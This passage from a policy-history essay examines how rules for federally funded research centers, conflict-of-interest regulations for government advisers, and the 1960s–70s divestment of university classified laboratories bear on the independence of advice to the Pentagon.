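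Having several sponsors could still help in disputes over smaller kinds of access. In 1971 the American military command in Vietnam barred the RAND researcher David Elliott from entering the country for another round of interviews. A member of the National Security Council staff had asked for the work, and White House officials pressed the command until it let him in. His reports then described how American and South Vietnamese operations had devastated the countryside. As Martini and colleagues note, the reports must have confirmed the command's belief that it should have kept him out. The White House could help Elliott because it outranked the command, but RAND had no higher sponsor to turn to when the order came from Nixon.

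The less flattering explanation is that RAND survived by becoming more cautious. The president who had put the 1969 letter on RAND letterhead was gone, and so were Ellsberg and Gurtov. Anyone who stayed had seen that one analyst's decision could endanger the whole corporation. Managers very likely became stricter about documents and more nervous about staff who criticized a war in public.

But the best evidence of caution comes from before the leak. Dozens of analysts attacked the letter in 1969, when RAND still had its clearance and most of its defense work, and some of them admitted they were protecting their jobs. The leak would have made that fear more reasonable, but the fear was already there. This caution doesn't show that RAND's findings about Vietnam were slanted, because an analyst who would never write to a newspaper might still give a general bad news in a classified briefing.

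RAND later asked Mai Elliott, who had worked for it in Vietnam and was married to David Elliott, to write its history of the war. In *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010), she argues that RAND was not simply an instrument of the US military. She interviewed many of the people involved, but a "file-clearing effort" had destroyed much of the internal correspondence, and she had no clearance to read the classified files.

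## The rules that govern federally funded research centers

The outcome of RAND's early disputes with the Air Force depended on the wording of one contract and on how much each side needed the other. A general regulation now covers every federally funded center from its creation to its closing. It requires each center to operate "in the public interest with objectivity and independence," but most of its detailed requirements concern costs, competition with companies and the sponsor's control, and few would help a center whose sponsor disliked its findings.

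### From the Bell Report to the 1990 regulation

In 1962 David Bell, President John F. Kennedy's budget director, led a review of how the government hired contractors for research. The Bell Report accepted that agencies needed outside scientists, but insisted that officials make the important decisions themselves and know enough to judge the work they bought.

The Pentagon still separates a center's advice from officials' decisions. According to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Federally Funded Research & Development Centers in the Mission* (1995), a study by outside advisers to the secretary of defense, a center may analyze budget options, help evaluate companies' proposals and help develop regulations, but officials must set the budget, choose the contractor and decide the policy.

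The centers got their present name in November 1967, when the chairman of an interagency science council sent federal agencies a memorandum defining them. According to Gallo, a center had to be separately incorporated or a distinct unit of its parent organization, do research under the government's direction, and have a relationship of about five years or more with its sponsoring agency. It also had to get at least 70 percent of its money from the government, a requirement repeated in 1984. None of the criteria concerned objectivity or conflicts of interest.

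The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which sets purchasing policy for the whole government, revised the rules in a 1984 policy letter. In February 1990 it put the letter's principles into the Federal Acquisition Regulation as section 35.017. Under that section, a center no longer needs a minimum percentage of federal funding to qualify, but the limits on its outside work have much the same effect.

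The Trump administration is rewriting the whole regulation to keep only what the law or sound purchasing requires. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026) requires its contracting officers to use the new text for research from February 1, 2026. The old section 35.017 stays in the published code until the government completes formal rulemaking, but sections 35.401 to 35.409 of *FAR Overhaul* have replaced it for Pentagon centers.

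Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 35 crosswalk*, a law firm's line-by-line comparison of the old and new text, shows that most of the changes are renumbering and plainer wording. A few have some substance. The old text said only that the government did not "intend" centers to use their privileged access to compete with companies, whereas the new text forbids it. The rewrite also dropped a sentence that made the sponsor responsible for checking that other agencies' work fits the center's purpose, although the work still has to fit. The criteria for reviewing a center before renewal are essentially those of 1990, and none of the changes gives a center more protection from its sponsor.

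### Creating a center

A sponsor that wants a new center must first verify that existing sources cannot meet its need effectively. It must publish its plan at least 90 days ahead and invite comments, which lets companies object that they could do the work. It also has to notify the White House science office, control costs, define the center's purpose clearly enough to distinguish its work from a contractor's, and have experts who can evaluate the results. The head of the agency must approve the center.

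A university or nonprofit usually runs the center, but the regulation also lets an industrial firm run it if the center is autonomous or a separate unit of the company. The center may not manufacture in quantity unless Congress authorizes it. Space Technology Laboratories, a subsidiary with its own board, might have met the separation requirement in 1959, but it would have had more trouble showing it was free of conflicts of interest.

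This test is mostly theoretical for the Pentagon. A law requires it to send Congress a report and wait 60 days before funding a center that did not exist in June 1986, and the defense appropriations act has banned new centers every year since 1993. The test still matters to civilian agencies and to any sponsor that wants to change a center's basic purpose.

The ban limits the system's growth, but it may also protect the existing centers. In 1961 the Army got away from Ellis Johnson by founding a new center and moving his staff into it, which the ban would now prevent. This protection is weak because a sponsor can keep a center and change the organization that runs it, as happened when the Arroyo Center moved from Caltech to RAND.

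The sponsor and the center then sign a sponsoring agreement. It has to cover the center's purpose, who gets the assets if the relationship ends, how the center will use any money it has saved, and whether it may work for anyone else. Sponsors can keep renewing the agreement for decades. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an Energy Department center, has operated under the same contract since 1964.

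Savings could keep a center's staff employed through a bad year. But savings often come from a fee like Aerospace's, and the sponsor decides whether to pay one. The agreement must also include a plan for using the savings. These controls make it hard for a center to save enough to survive without its sponsor.

### Access, disclosure and conflicts of interest

A center has special access to companies' confidential data and to the agency's own files, employees and facilities, so the rules on commercial interests are strict.

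The Department of Defense's *Conflict of Interest Policies and Procedures to be Included in FFRDC Sponsoring* requires each parent organization to have a written policy on gifts, outside activities and financial interests. The organization must screen everyone from trustees and chief executives to consultants and subcontractors' employees. It must also report conflicts as soon as it identifies them, give a yearly account of how it dealt with them, and audit its own compliance. In 2019 GAO found that the policies of all five Pentagon study centers met the government's requirements.

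The Department of Defense also may not fund a center if one of its trustees sits on the board of a for-profit company with a Pentagon contract. This rule has a large exception, since the trustee may stay if the Pentagon has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy for its board.

The center must also disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. This duty would be hard to reconcile with the way RAND stored the secret Vietnam history. The regulation does not require the sponsor, in return, to explain to the center why it has cut a project or delayed a report. Disclosure can also alert the sponsor to an awkward study early enough for the sponsor to narrow or stop it.

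The Department of Defense's *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), usually called Instruction 5000.77, sets out the Pentagon's procedures for creating, managing, overseeing and closing its centers. As Gallo notes, university-affiliated centers do not face the same active oversight as FFRDCs, whose sponsors must approve work before it goes on contract. The general regulation does not guarantee either of the rights RAND had in 1946, to start its own research and to decline requests, so a center has them only if its agreement or contract provides them.

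### Limits on work and growth

A center may not compete with companies for federal contracts, though it can describe its capabilities to an agency that asks. The Pentagon makes an exception for its three laboratories, but not its study centers, to answer solicitations for research and technology transfer programs. Other agencies may bring work to a center only if its sponsor permits it and the private sector cannot do the work.

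Congress also caps the number of staff-years that the Pentagon's centers can work. According to the Department of Defense, sponsors usually ask for far more staff time than the cap allows. Officials told GAO in 2018 that they had to postpone some work to later years.

The ceiling limits staffing more directly than spending. According to GAO, Aerospace's technical staff-years held steady at about 1,520 from fiscal 2019 to fiscal 2021, while the Pentagon's annual spending there rose from $563 million to $605 million.

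Under this limit, more offices want the centers' time than can get it. A center that annoys one office and loses a project can probably find another project, which makes it less dependent on any single office. Work for civilian agencies doesn't count toward the limit, so an organization that wants to grow also has a reason to find sponsors outside the Pentagon.

But the Pentagon officials who divide the staff-years among the centers could also punish a center by giving it fewer. The Defense Business Board, a group of executives that advises the Pentagon, could not tell how rigorously the officials decided each center's share.

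### Renewal and closing

Before each renewal, the sponsor has to consider whether it still needs the center's work and whether someone else could do it. It also assesses how well the center has met its needs and whether the managers control costs. It must also confirm that the center still meets the criteria for creating such a center.

The regulation lists objectivity as part of how well the center meets the sponsor's needs, in the same item as quick response and familiarity with those needs. It does not define objectivity or require an outside opinion on it. A sponsor that finds its center stubborn could therefore record the problem as poor responsiveness, and might sincerely see it that way.

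The head of the sponsoring agency makes the final decision on whether to drop a center, and the regulation provides no appeal. A general who is angry with a center therefore has to persuade a civilian secretary before the Air Force can drop it, but the center has no protection if the secretary is angry too.

A sponsor that decides to leave must tell the other agencies that use the center and give them a chance to take it over. If none does, the center has to shut down in stages. This rule would have done little for the Army's office at Johns Hopkins, which had no other important customer. It helps a center with several users more, as long as one of them has the money to take over and doesn't answer to the same secretary as the departing sponsor.

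Outsiders see little of how sponsors judge their centers. GAO reported in 2022 that even the Pentagon's central research office could see the sponsors' yearly assessments only if the sponsors chose to share them, and some had resisted requests for details such as spending on individual projects. GAO recommended that Instruction 5000.77 require yearly performance reports, mainly to help the Pentagon find duplicated work and set priorities. The reports would also make it harder for a sponsor to turn against a center without anyone else noticing.

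The Department of Homeland Security surveys the officials who use its centers' work. GAO found in 2024 that the survey information was incomplete and that the department had not thoroughly analyzed the written comments. Better surveys would help, but officials may not judge a study fairly if they dislike its findings.

### Which dangers the rules address

| Danger | Rules that address it | Who applies them |
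|---|---|---|
| A commercial interest biases the center's advice | Freedom from organizational conflicts of interest; no quantity manufacturing; limits on trustees' other boards; screening of staff | Sponsor and its contracting officers |
| The center takes work from companies | No competing for federal contracts; limits on outside work; a search for alternatives before creating a center; public notice | Sponsor |
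| The center grows or costs too much | Staff-year ceiling; yearly ban on new Pentagon centers; cost controls; a plan for savings | Congress (ceiling and ban); sponsor (the rest) |
| The center hides things from its sponsor or drifts from its purpose | Full disclosure; approval of work; review before renewal | Sponsor |
| The sponsor punishes the center for its findings | Continuity of support; long-term agreements; a chance for another agency to take over | Sponsor |

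Only four of the eighteen rules in the table protect a center from industry, and another four protect companies from the center. The rest are mostly about money and control. These counts are a crude measure, since some rules matter far more than others.

The sponsor's dominance is much clearer. Apart from the ceiling and the ban on new centers, the sponsor applies nearly every rule, including the three that protect the center from the sponsor.

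Continuity of support is probably the most useful of those three. The sponsor must keep its support reasonably steady, as far as its own needs and the agreement allow. If this rule had existed in 1961, RAND could have argued that halving its budget broke the rule. The Air Force could have replied that its needs had changed, and it would have been the one to decide whether they had. Still, a written duty gives other officials something to cite when they object to a sudden cut.

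A five-year agreement also gives researchers some time to deliver bad news before the next review, though less as the review approaches. It does not protect them from budget cuts in the meantime.

### The dispute with commercial competitors

Companies had complained about the centers since the early 1960s. By the 1990s they had a stronger case, because many of them sold the kinds of engineering and analysis that had once been hard to find outside the centers. A 1984 law on competition in federal purchasing lets agencies give work to a center without taking bids, so a company often had no chance to show that it could do the job better or for less.

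Congress ordered the Defense Science Board to study the centers' role, and a task force under Robert Hermann reported in April 1995. Its members thought highly of the centers and unanimously recommended keeping them. They doubted that the Pentagon could put the core work out to bid without losing much of its value. That value came from long institutional memory, closeness to the sponsor, and companies' willingness to share confidential data with an organization that had no stake in the business.

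But the task force also found "significant distrust" of how the Pentagon used the centers. Companies suspected it of giving the centers work that should have been open to bids, but could not check because officials made these decisions out of public view. The task force heard testimony that abuses had occurred.

Aerospace and MITRE, both systems engineering centers, were the hardest cases for the task force. Centers of this kind accounted for 58 percent of the Pentagon's spending on its research centers, compared with about 15 percent for study centers, and for-profit companies could do similar work. The task force considered letting the centers' parent corporations compete for other business, or abolishing the centers' special status and using competitive contracts of up to 15 years. After a long debate, it decided that either change would put the relationship with the sponsor at too much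 risk.

Hermann's group had a narrow idea of independence. It wanted constraints on the centers "to ensure independence from interests that may conflict with sponsor interests." By that standard, a center is independent if it has no loyalty to anyone except its sponsor. The group credited the centers with trying to limit pressure to adopt their sponsors' official positions, but its recommendations could have increased that pressure.

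It asked Congress to lift the funding ceilings and the salary limits that it thought would drive away good people. In return, the centers and their parent corporations would take on other kinds of work only when the Pentagon judged it to be in the national interest. For RAND, this would have given the Pentagon a say over any further diversification.

To rebuild trust, the group also proposed a permanent panel of outsiders to monitor how the Pentagon used the centers. The Pentagon set one up in November 1995 under Gordon England, and within a year the panel concluded that the centers were doing far too much. The Pentagon published the panel's unanimous report in January 1997.

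England's panel agreed that the centers' work was good but thought much of it no longer needed a special institution. Car rental companies now used operations research, and a large commercial space industry had developed. The panel worried that centers without competitors had too little reason to keep up with new software and communications technology, and that the Pentagon would eventually get worse advice.

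The 1984 policy letter had required each center to describe its mission precisely enough to distinguish its work from a contractor's. The panel found the descriptions too general to be useful. It wanted to limit each study and systems engineering center to specific projects that nobody else could do, open the rest of the work to bids, and close any center that these limits left too small.

These changes would probably have made advisers more dependent on the offices they advised. A company that has to win each study from the same office has more reason to please it than a center with a five-year agreement. A list of specific projects would also have ended the kind of freedom RAND had under its 1946 contract.

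When Craig Fields, the board's chairman, forwarded the report that April, he noted the "unusually strong adverse reactions" of senior officials who used the centers' work, attached the Pentagon's comments and encouraged readers to consider them alongside the report. The reaction shows that these officials valued the centers, but it is weak evidence that they were getting frank advice, because people also value advisers who agree with them.

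The centers largely survived. The Pentagon had eleven when England's panel met and has ten now.

According to Gallo, the Professional Services Council, a trade association for contractors, claimed in 2012 that a 2009 law had produced many engineering companies free of conflicts of interest, so the Pentagon no longer needed special centers for this work. In 2016 the Defense Business Board agreed that companies could supply most of the technical services, but it still saw good reasons to use a center when the work involved potential conflicts of interest, competitors' confidential information or deep historical knowledge.

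### The Defense Research Enterprise Review of 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a 90-day assessment of the Pentagon's laboratories and research centers. Joseph Jewell, the assistant secretary for science and technology, led it. According to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise* (2026), his team identified almost 90 institutions, collected more than 200 submissions and visited 30 sites, including three of the ten FFRDCs. A panel of outside experts also contributed, but Jewell's office supervises the institutions it assessed, so the review was not independent.

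In the report, which the Pentagon released on June 24, the reviewers found that "most overlap is driven by mission need" and that the evidence did not justify merging or eliminating institutions, according to Defense News' *The Pentagon's research infrastructure is deteriorating, study finds* (2026). They instead wanted to fix the system around the institutions, including how the Pentagon funds, measures and governs them.

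The review could have addressed a sponsor's power over its center, but the recommendations the Pentagon publicized are more practical. The reviewers proposed creating a separate construction fund for laboratories, whose buildings are more than 45 years old on average, and raising the limit for small construction projects from $9 million to $20 million. They also proposed using AI to speed up security clearances and creating searchable databases of test facilities and inventions. Bennet adds a proposal for better communication among the laboratories, FFRDCs and university centers. None of these proposals would give anyone besides the sponsor a larger role in judging a center's objectivity.

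The review did provide new evidence for the original reason to put research outside the civil service. The government's main defense laboratories had lost about 14 percent of their staff to a federal hiring freeze, a resignation program and other disruptions, and the reviewers called much of the loss "indiscriminate."

When the report came out, the Pentagon had not started to carry out its recommendations, according to Aerospace America. Jewell later told DefenseScoop that teams were working on all 14, and that some might need new laws.

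## Rules for companies that both advise the government and sell to it

The government bars its federally funded centers from most commercial business but places no such general ban on ordinary companies. A defense firm can help the Navy plan a ship from one office and sell the Navy radars from another, and an AI lab could do the same with software. Officials instead check these companies for organizational conflicts of interest one contract at a time.

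The main rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026). They apply to companies and nonprofits, including nonprofits that the government created and funds. The strictest rule covers the role that Space Technology Laboratories once had. A contractor that directs the engineering of a system, without overall responsibility for developing or producing it, may not supply the system or its major components. It also may not work as a subcontractor or consultant to a supplier.

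### Three kinds of conflict

Lawyers sort these conflicts into three kinds, and the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a proposed rewrite of the conflict rules, defines all three.

*Biased ground rules* arise when a company helps set the requirements for a contract that it may later bid on. Suppose an agency hires a company to define how its rocket fuels must perform, and both know that the agency will use the definition to choose a fuel producer. The company could specify a burning temperature that only its own fuel reaches. It might do this without dishonest intent, because engineers tend to think the features they know best are the important ones. The current rules bar the company from winning the contract to develop or produce the fuel.

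A company has *impaired objectivity* when it has an interest in the outcome of something it is supposed to judge impartially. A contractor that inspects new software for an agency has this conflict if its sister company wrote the software. It also has the conflict if a competitor wrote the software, because the contractor would gain from a bad report. A company can have this conflict even if it sells the government no products. For example, a consultant that helps an agency regulate an industry while advising a company in that industry has a reason to be lenient with its client.

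*Unequal access to information* gives a company an unfair advantage when the government lets it see something that would help it win a contract and that other bidders cannot see. For example, an agency may pay a company to settle the final accounts on finished contracts. The company sees a rival's confidential costs, so when the rival's contract next comes up for bidding, the company knows how low it has to bid.

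A company can face all three conflicts in a single job. For example, one that helps the Air Force buy a satellite might draft the specifications, grade the proposals and see every bidder's prices.

Some advantages are acceptable. A company that has run an agency's computers for five years will understand them better than its competitors do, and the 2025 proposal calls this a "natural advantage" that is not necessarily unfair. The current rules also exempt development work. A company that writes specifications for equipment already on the market may not sell that equipment to the government for a reasonable period, but a company that develops new electronic equipment and then writes the specifications for it may supply it. According to the regulation, agencies normally hire the most advanced firms for development work, and those firms will unavoidably have a head start in production.

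That reasoning is sensible, but the exception is large. The few companies that understand a new technology well enough to write the requirements are usually the ones developing it, so the rule against biased ground rules is weakest when the government has few other experts to consult.

The rules also define "the same system" narrowly. A company that directs the engineering of a submarine's powerplant may not supply turbines or propellers for it, but may sell the Navy navigation equipment for the same submarine. If the government cancels a system and later pursues the same purpose in a fundamentally different way, the original adviser may supply the replacement.

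### What a contracting officer does

The contracting officer, the official who awards and signs the contract, must look for conflicts of interest as early as possible, with help from lawyers and technical specialists. If the officer finds a significant one, the chief of the contracting office must approve a written plan for dealing with it before the agency invites bids. The invitation then describes the conflict and the limits the winner will have to accept.

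The regulation requires officers to "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" significant conflicts before awarding a contract, but gives them few specific procedures. The 2025 proposal describes the options in more detail.

A contracting officer can avoid a conflict of interest by changing what the contractor is hired to do. For example, an agency can hire a contractor to count the failed welds in a hull and have its own staff decide whether the ship is safe, because counting leaves less room for bias than judging safety. The agency can also ask several contractors for advice instead of one, or disqualify a bidder.

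A ban on later bidding lets a company advise an agency if it forgoes the business that might follow. The ban has to end on a specific date or at a specific event. It might end when the agency awards the first production contract, or last for the entire life of a weapon. A company can then decide, before it bids on the advisory work, whether that work is worth more than the sales it would give up. Such bans also apply to contracts that have nothing to do with weapons. For example, a company that designs a training curriculum for an agency's staff cannot win the contract to teach it if the agency used the design to invite bids.

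Mitigation reduces the risk while keeping the company on the job. In one method, the company gives the part of the work that involves the conflict to a subcontractor with no stake in the result. Under the 2025 proposal, this helps only if the company has no influence over how the subcontractor does that part. Such separation is hard to achieve because the subcontractor may want more business from the company. A subcontractor's engineer asked to evaluate the main contractor's radar is then in much the same position as a research center evaluating its sponsor's radar.

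If none of these methods works, the officer can withhold the contract after telling the company why and giving it a chance to respond. The agency can also waive the rules and hire an adviser that it knows has a conflict. The waiver request must be in writing and describe the extent of the conflict, and only the agency head or a senior contracting official may approve it.

### Why a firewall cannot cure bias

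A firewall here is a barrier that keeps information from moving between parts of a company. It can include separate offices, restricted computer systems, nondisclosure agreements, and separate pay arrangements that keep one group from profiting from the other's success.

A firewall can work well against unequal access to information. If six employees have seen a rival's prices but the people preparing the company's bid cannot learn them, the prices don't improve the bid. The company has to set up the firewall before the information spreads, though. Once the bidding team knows the prices, the agency's best remaining option may be to share the information with every bidder, which requires the rival's permission if the rival owns it.

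Impaired objectivity is different because the bias does not depend on secret information. Even if the inspector cannot see the sales department's files, she knows who employs her, what her employer sells and which finding would hurt it. Separate pay may help a little, but her career still depends on the same company.

Biased ground rules are also hard to fix this way. The drafters already know their employer's products. Any bias is in the requirements when the agency publishes them, so the bidding team can benefit without speaking to the drafters.

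GAO applied this reasoning in a 1995 decision, *Aetna Government Health Plans*. The Department of Defense traces the definitions of the different kinds of conflict to that decision. GAO also hears bid protests, which are companies' formal complaints about how an agency awarded a contract. The department was buying health care for military families, and a consulting firm helped it evaluate the proposals while the firm's affiliate was a subcontractor to the winning bidder. GAO upheld the protest because the department had not reasonably dealt with the conflict. It held that separating the two affiliates might keep one bidder from having information the others lacked, but could not make the evaluator impartial.

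The 2025 proposal follows the same logic, with some flexibility. Where impaired objectivity creates a significant risk, an officer should not accept a firewall as the company's only protection. For a future contract, the officer may let an affiliate of the adviser, but not the adviser itself, compete if strong barriers separate the two and the government benefits, for instance because very few companies work in the field.

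Protests give companies a strong reason to watch one another, since the loser of a large contract will look hard for the winner's conflicts of interest. But an accusation is not enough to disqualify a bidder. The proposal would require facts and rule out "mere innuendo and supposition." This standard would also protect companies from competitors who use the conflict rules to get them disqualified.

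This kind of enforcement works best when a company has lost a competition and can file a bid protest. If a consultant persuades an agency to buy something unnecessary but wins no further work as a result, there may be no such company, and the taxpayers who would bear the cost cannot file a protest.

### The 2009 act and two companies that broke up

Congress chose a stricter approach for the Pentagon's largest weapons programs in the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009. The act required the Pentagon to get systems engineering advice on these programs from FFRDCs or other sources independent of the main contractor. It also generally barred a company that provided such technical assistance, and its affiliates, from being the main contractor or a major subcontractor on the same weapon. Congress allowed limited exceptions so that the Pentagon could still consult companies with rare expertise.

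The 2009 act covered a company's affiliates, which mattered most to the big defense firms. They could not avoid the rule by moving their advisers into a subsidiary. They had to choose between advising and building on each program, or sell one of the businesses. The earlier hardware ban on Ramo-Wooldridge had not extended to its backer, Thompson Products, which remained free to make missile parts.

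The Pentagon's first draft of the new rules was broader than the act required. The Pentagon proposed replacing the general conflict rules in all its purchasing, and planned to limit its version to major weapons programs once the government had revised the general rules. In June 2026, it asked to keep collecting information from contractors about conflicts in its major programs, according to Govly's *DoD Request for Comments on Information Collection for Organizational Conflicts of Interest* (2026).

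Northrop Grumman, which builds aircraft and satellites, decided to sell its advisory business, TASC, a few months after the act passed. Investors led by General Atlantic and KKR agreed in November 2009 to pay $1.65 billion. Northrop said it wanted to align itself with the government's new standards on conflicts of interest, and the timing supports this explanation. But the Pentagon had not yet proposed its detailed rules, so no regulation forced the sale. Northrop could have kept TASC and turned down the contracts that created conflicts. The price presumably influenced its decision, as did the value of the weapons contracts that TASC's advice might have barred it from taking.

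The 2013 breakup of Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) is a weaker example. The original company renamed itself Leidos and kept its national security, health and engineering businesses, while a new company took the SAIC name and most of the technical and computer services. Executives gave conflicts of interest as one reason, since work in one part of the company had kept other parts from bidding on contracts. They also wanted to lower the services business's overhead, because defense budgets were shrinking and agencies were paying more attention to price. That could have justified the split by itself. The older conflict rules also restricted bidding, so it is hard to say how much the 2009 act added.

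These cases are fairly good evidence that conflict rules can make a company lose enough business to change its structure, but much weaker evidence about whether the government got better advice. A separate company can bid for more work than a conflicted subsidiary, so the owners have a financial reason to split off the subsidiary even if its advice was never biased.

The breakups also weakened one of the arguments for FFRDCs. Gallo reports that a contractors' trade association claimed in 2012 that a 2009 law had produced many conflict-free engineering firms, and the association could cite companies like TASC. But TASC's change of ownership removed only its conflict with Northrop's products. The company still sold most of its advice to the military and intelligence agencies and needed them to renew its contracts.

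### The 2022 act and the unfinished rule

The government has been trying to rewrite the general rules for much longer. Congress ordered a review in its defense authorization act for fiscal 2009, and the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Organizational Conflicts of Interest* (2011) proposed new rules as a result. Officials never made the rules final and withdrew the proposal in March 2021, explaining that too much time had passed.

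By then Congress also faced a public outcry over a consultancy that had advised drug companies and the Food and Drug Administration at the same time, according to *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*, an analysis by the law firm Haynes Boone. Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which President Joe Biden signed on December 27, 2022. The law required the government to define the three kinds of conflict, provide examples and write standard contract clauses. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, the group of agencies that writes the purchasing rules, missed its summer 2024 deadline for finishing this work.

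The FAR Council published its proposal on January 15, 2025. Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule* describes it as a full rewrite that keeps much of the old rule's substance and adds principles from years of protest decisions. The agencies already used the three kinds of conflict as the standard classification, but the current regulation names only the broader aims of preventing bias and unfair competitive advantage.

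The proposal would make companies do more of the work of finding conflicts. Bidders would have to disclose their relevant interests and any current bans on their bidding. If a new conflict arose after the award, the company would have to report it in writing within five days. Its examples also extend beyond weapons and equipment to cases such as a contractor that advises an agency on national security while providing similar services to a foreign government with opposing interests.

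The new rules would cover contracts for commercial services but not commercial products, because the council reasoned that the government is especially vulnerable when it buys services such as consulting. A company could sell an agency a standard product without filing these disclosures for the sale, but would have to file them if it bid on a contract to advise the agency about what to buy.

The most important change concerns impaired objectivity. Under existing protest decisions, an officer who finds a conflict must show that the agency has adequately mitigated it. The proposal would let the officer accept some risk of biased advice if the expected benefits outweighed it and the agency could manage the remaining risk. Accepting the risk of an unfair competitive advantage would require a waiver from a more senior official.

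A practical argument for this difference is that an agency that knows its adviser has an interest can discount the advice or get a second opinion, while a losing bidder cannot get a fair competition after the fact. Still, the proposal would protect competitors more firmly than the quality of the advice. It also assumes that the agency knows enough to notice a slanted recommendation, which is least likely when it hired the adviser because its own staff lacked the expertise.

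The wider rewrite of the acquisition regulation has since gone ahead without the proposal. The January proposal would move the conflict rules from Part 9, which covers contractors' qualifications, to Part 3, which covers business ethics. But when the government issued interim text for Part 3, the GSA, which manages much of the government's buying, said the text did not implement the proposal and left it to "subsequent policy." The official regulatory agenda in the Federal Register (2025) still listed the proposal as a separate project that September.

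In June 2026 the council proposed permanent text for Part 3. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity Specific Process* describes that part as covering improper business practices and personal conflicts of interest, which suggests that the rules on organizational conflicts had not moved there. The council proposed a new Part 9 on September 18, 2026, with comments due a month later. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), the council had by then begun eight of the twelve rulemakings needed to replace the whole regulation and had given no date for finalizing that month's proposals. The old Subpart 9.5 was still in the published code in March 2026, more than three years after Congress ordered its replacement.

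### A contractor under pressure from its customer

The 2025 proposal defines an organizational conflict of interest as a problem that comes from a company's "other activities or relationships with other entities." This definition does not cover sponsor dependence, a company's need to please the agency that hired it, so finalizing the proposal would not help an honest adviser whose customer dislikes its findings.

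If a government office dislikes a consulting firm's study and hires another firm for the next one, the first firm can protest if the agency broke the rules of the competition. But the conflict-of-interest rules give it no grounds to claim that the office punished it for its findings.

The bans on later bidding come closest to addressing this problem, since they are meant to keep a company from slanting its advice in the hope of future work. But they only stop the company from winning certain other contracts, such as the one to build what it recommended. The company can still hope that the same office will hire it for another study, and a long ban may make that study more important to the company by cutting off other business.

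As with the rules for FFRDCs, the agency controls most of the enforcement. Its own officer decides whether a conflict exists, and its leaders can waive the rules.

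## Universities that gave up their classified laboratories, 1967 to 1973

In the late 1960s, students and professors at several American universities worried that secret weapons research did not belong in a university at all, a concern the conflict-of-interest rules did not address. MIT and Stanford each responded by giving up a large laboratory, but neither required the laboratory to stop its military work as a condition of leaving.

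### What the universities gained

Universities began running military laboratories during the Second World War. In 1941, MIT's president, Karl Compton, predicted that war research would "presage a new prosperity for science and engineering," according to Science for the People's *Selling the Tree of Knowledge*. His prediction proved right for MIT. Understanding Society's *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) recounts how the armed forces added to their existing university contracts during the Cold War and set up new laboratories for universities to run.

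By the late 1960s MIT received $108 million a year from the Pentagon, more than any other university, according to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*. Only $17 million of that paid for research on campus, and little of that work was secret. Most of the rest went to two "special laboratories," which accounted for almost 70 percent of the $176 million MIT spent on research in fiscal 1969. One, Lincoln Laboratory, had developed a radar that could detect fighters under the jungle canopy in Vietnam. The other, the Instrumentation Laboratory, founded by the engineer Charles Stark Draper in the 1930s, designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's submarine-launched missiles.

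The laboratories helped pay for the rest of the university through overhead, the share of a contract that covers an institution's general costs. The Boston Globe (1971) put the Instrumentation Laboratory's contribution at about $5 million a year. The laboratory was also useful for teaching, and scores of Draper's students had done their thesis research there, according to a release from the MIT News Office (1966).

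Stanford founded the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which became its largest military laboratory, in 1946 to do research for companies and help the regional economy. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) explains that company contracts didn't cover the institute's expenses, and Stanford had to advance it about $600,000. A new director sought military contracts, and within a few years revenue rose from $2 million to $10 million. By 1965 military work brought in almost two-thirds of SRI's revenue. In 1968 the institute had 1,500 professional staff, 50 percent more than Stanford had faculty members, and it was studying chemical weapons and ways to fight guerrillas in Thailand.

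### Secrecy and the war

Some critics objected to the secrecy. Academic researchers normally publish their work so that anyone can check it, but most of the people who might find a mistake in a classified thesis can't read it. Howard Johnson, MIT's president from 1966 to 1971, recalled that he was surprised when he first learned that some students' theses were classified, and that he wondered what was in them.

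Others objected to the war in Vietnam and to nuclear weapons, and would have opposed this research even if the laboratories had published all of it. Moving a laboratory off campus could satisfy critics of secret research at universities, but not these opponents.

Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, finds that the physicists who built the atomic bomb had mostly treated weapons work as a matter for each scientist's conscience. By the late 1960s, the argument was about what institutions should do. Brooks (1973), in *A Report from the Front*, asked whether a university that helped develop multiple nuclear warheads was endorsing their deployment, in which case declining the contract would also be a political act.

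Defenders of classified work also appealed to academic freedom. The Stanford engineer Frederick Terman argued that it included a professor's right to accept a secret contract. He pointed out that Harvard had publicly banned such research but let its professors do it as consultants or in cooperation with MIT. In 1966 Stanford's administration admitted that a campus laboratory had worked for the CIA for eight years. A faculty committee then spent a year reviewing the university's classified projects and found little evidence that secrecy had damaged academic values.

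### MIT tries to convert a missile laboratory

On March 4, 1969, students and faculty at MIT stopped their research for a day to protest the military's use of science. They soon concentrated on the Instrumentation Laboratory's work for Poseidon, a Navy missile that could send several warheads to different targets. They feared it would speed up the arms race. When students marched on the laboratory in April, Draper met them and invited some of them to lunch, according to the laboratory's own history, *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998).

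Johnson refused to halt all weapons research. He instead appointed a panel of students, faculty and laboratory staff under William Pounds, the dean of MIT's management school. The Pounds panel wanted MIT to keep both laboratories and change what they did. It recommended that they:

- gradually start research on domestic and social problems and reduce their secret work;
- refuse to develop prototype weapons, except in a grave national emergency;
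- work more closely with students and professors on campus;
- submit to a standing committee that would advise the president on which projects to accept.

Many of the student activists also wanted MIT to keep the laboratories, because as their owner it could order them to change direction. MIT had rarely tried to do so, and Time magazine reported that MIT's administrators had almost no control over which projects the two laboratories took on.

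In October the executive committee of MIT's governing board decided that the university should not take on new work designing weapons for deployment, but could still develop technology with military uses. The faculty voted 450 to 11 to try out the panel's recommendations, and Johnson declared the academic year a trial.

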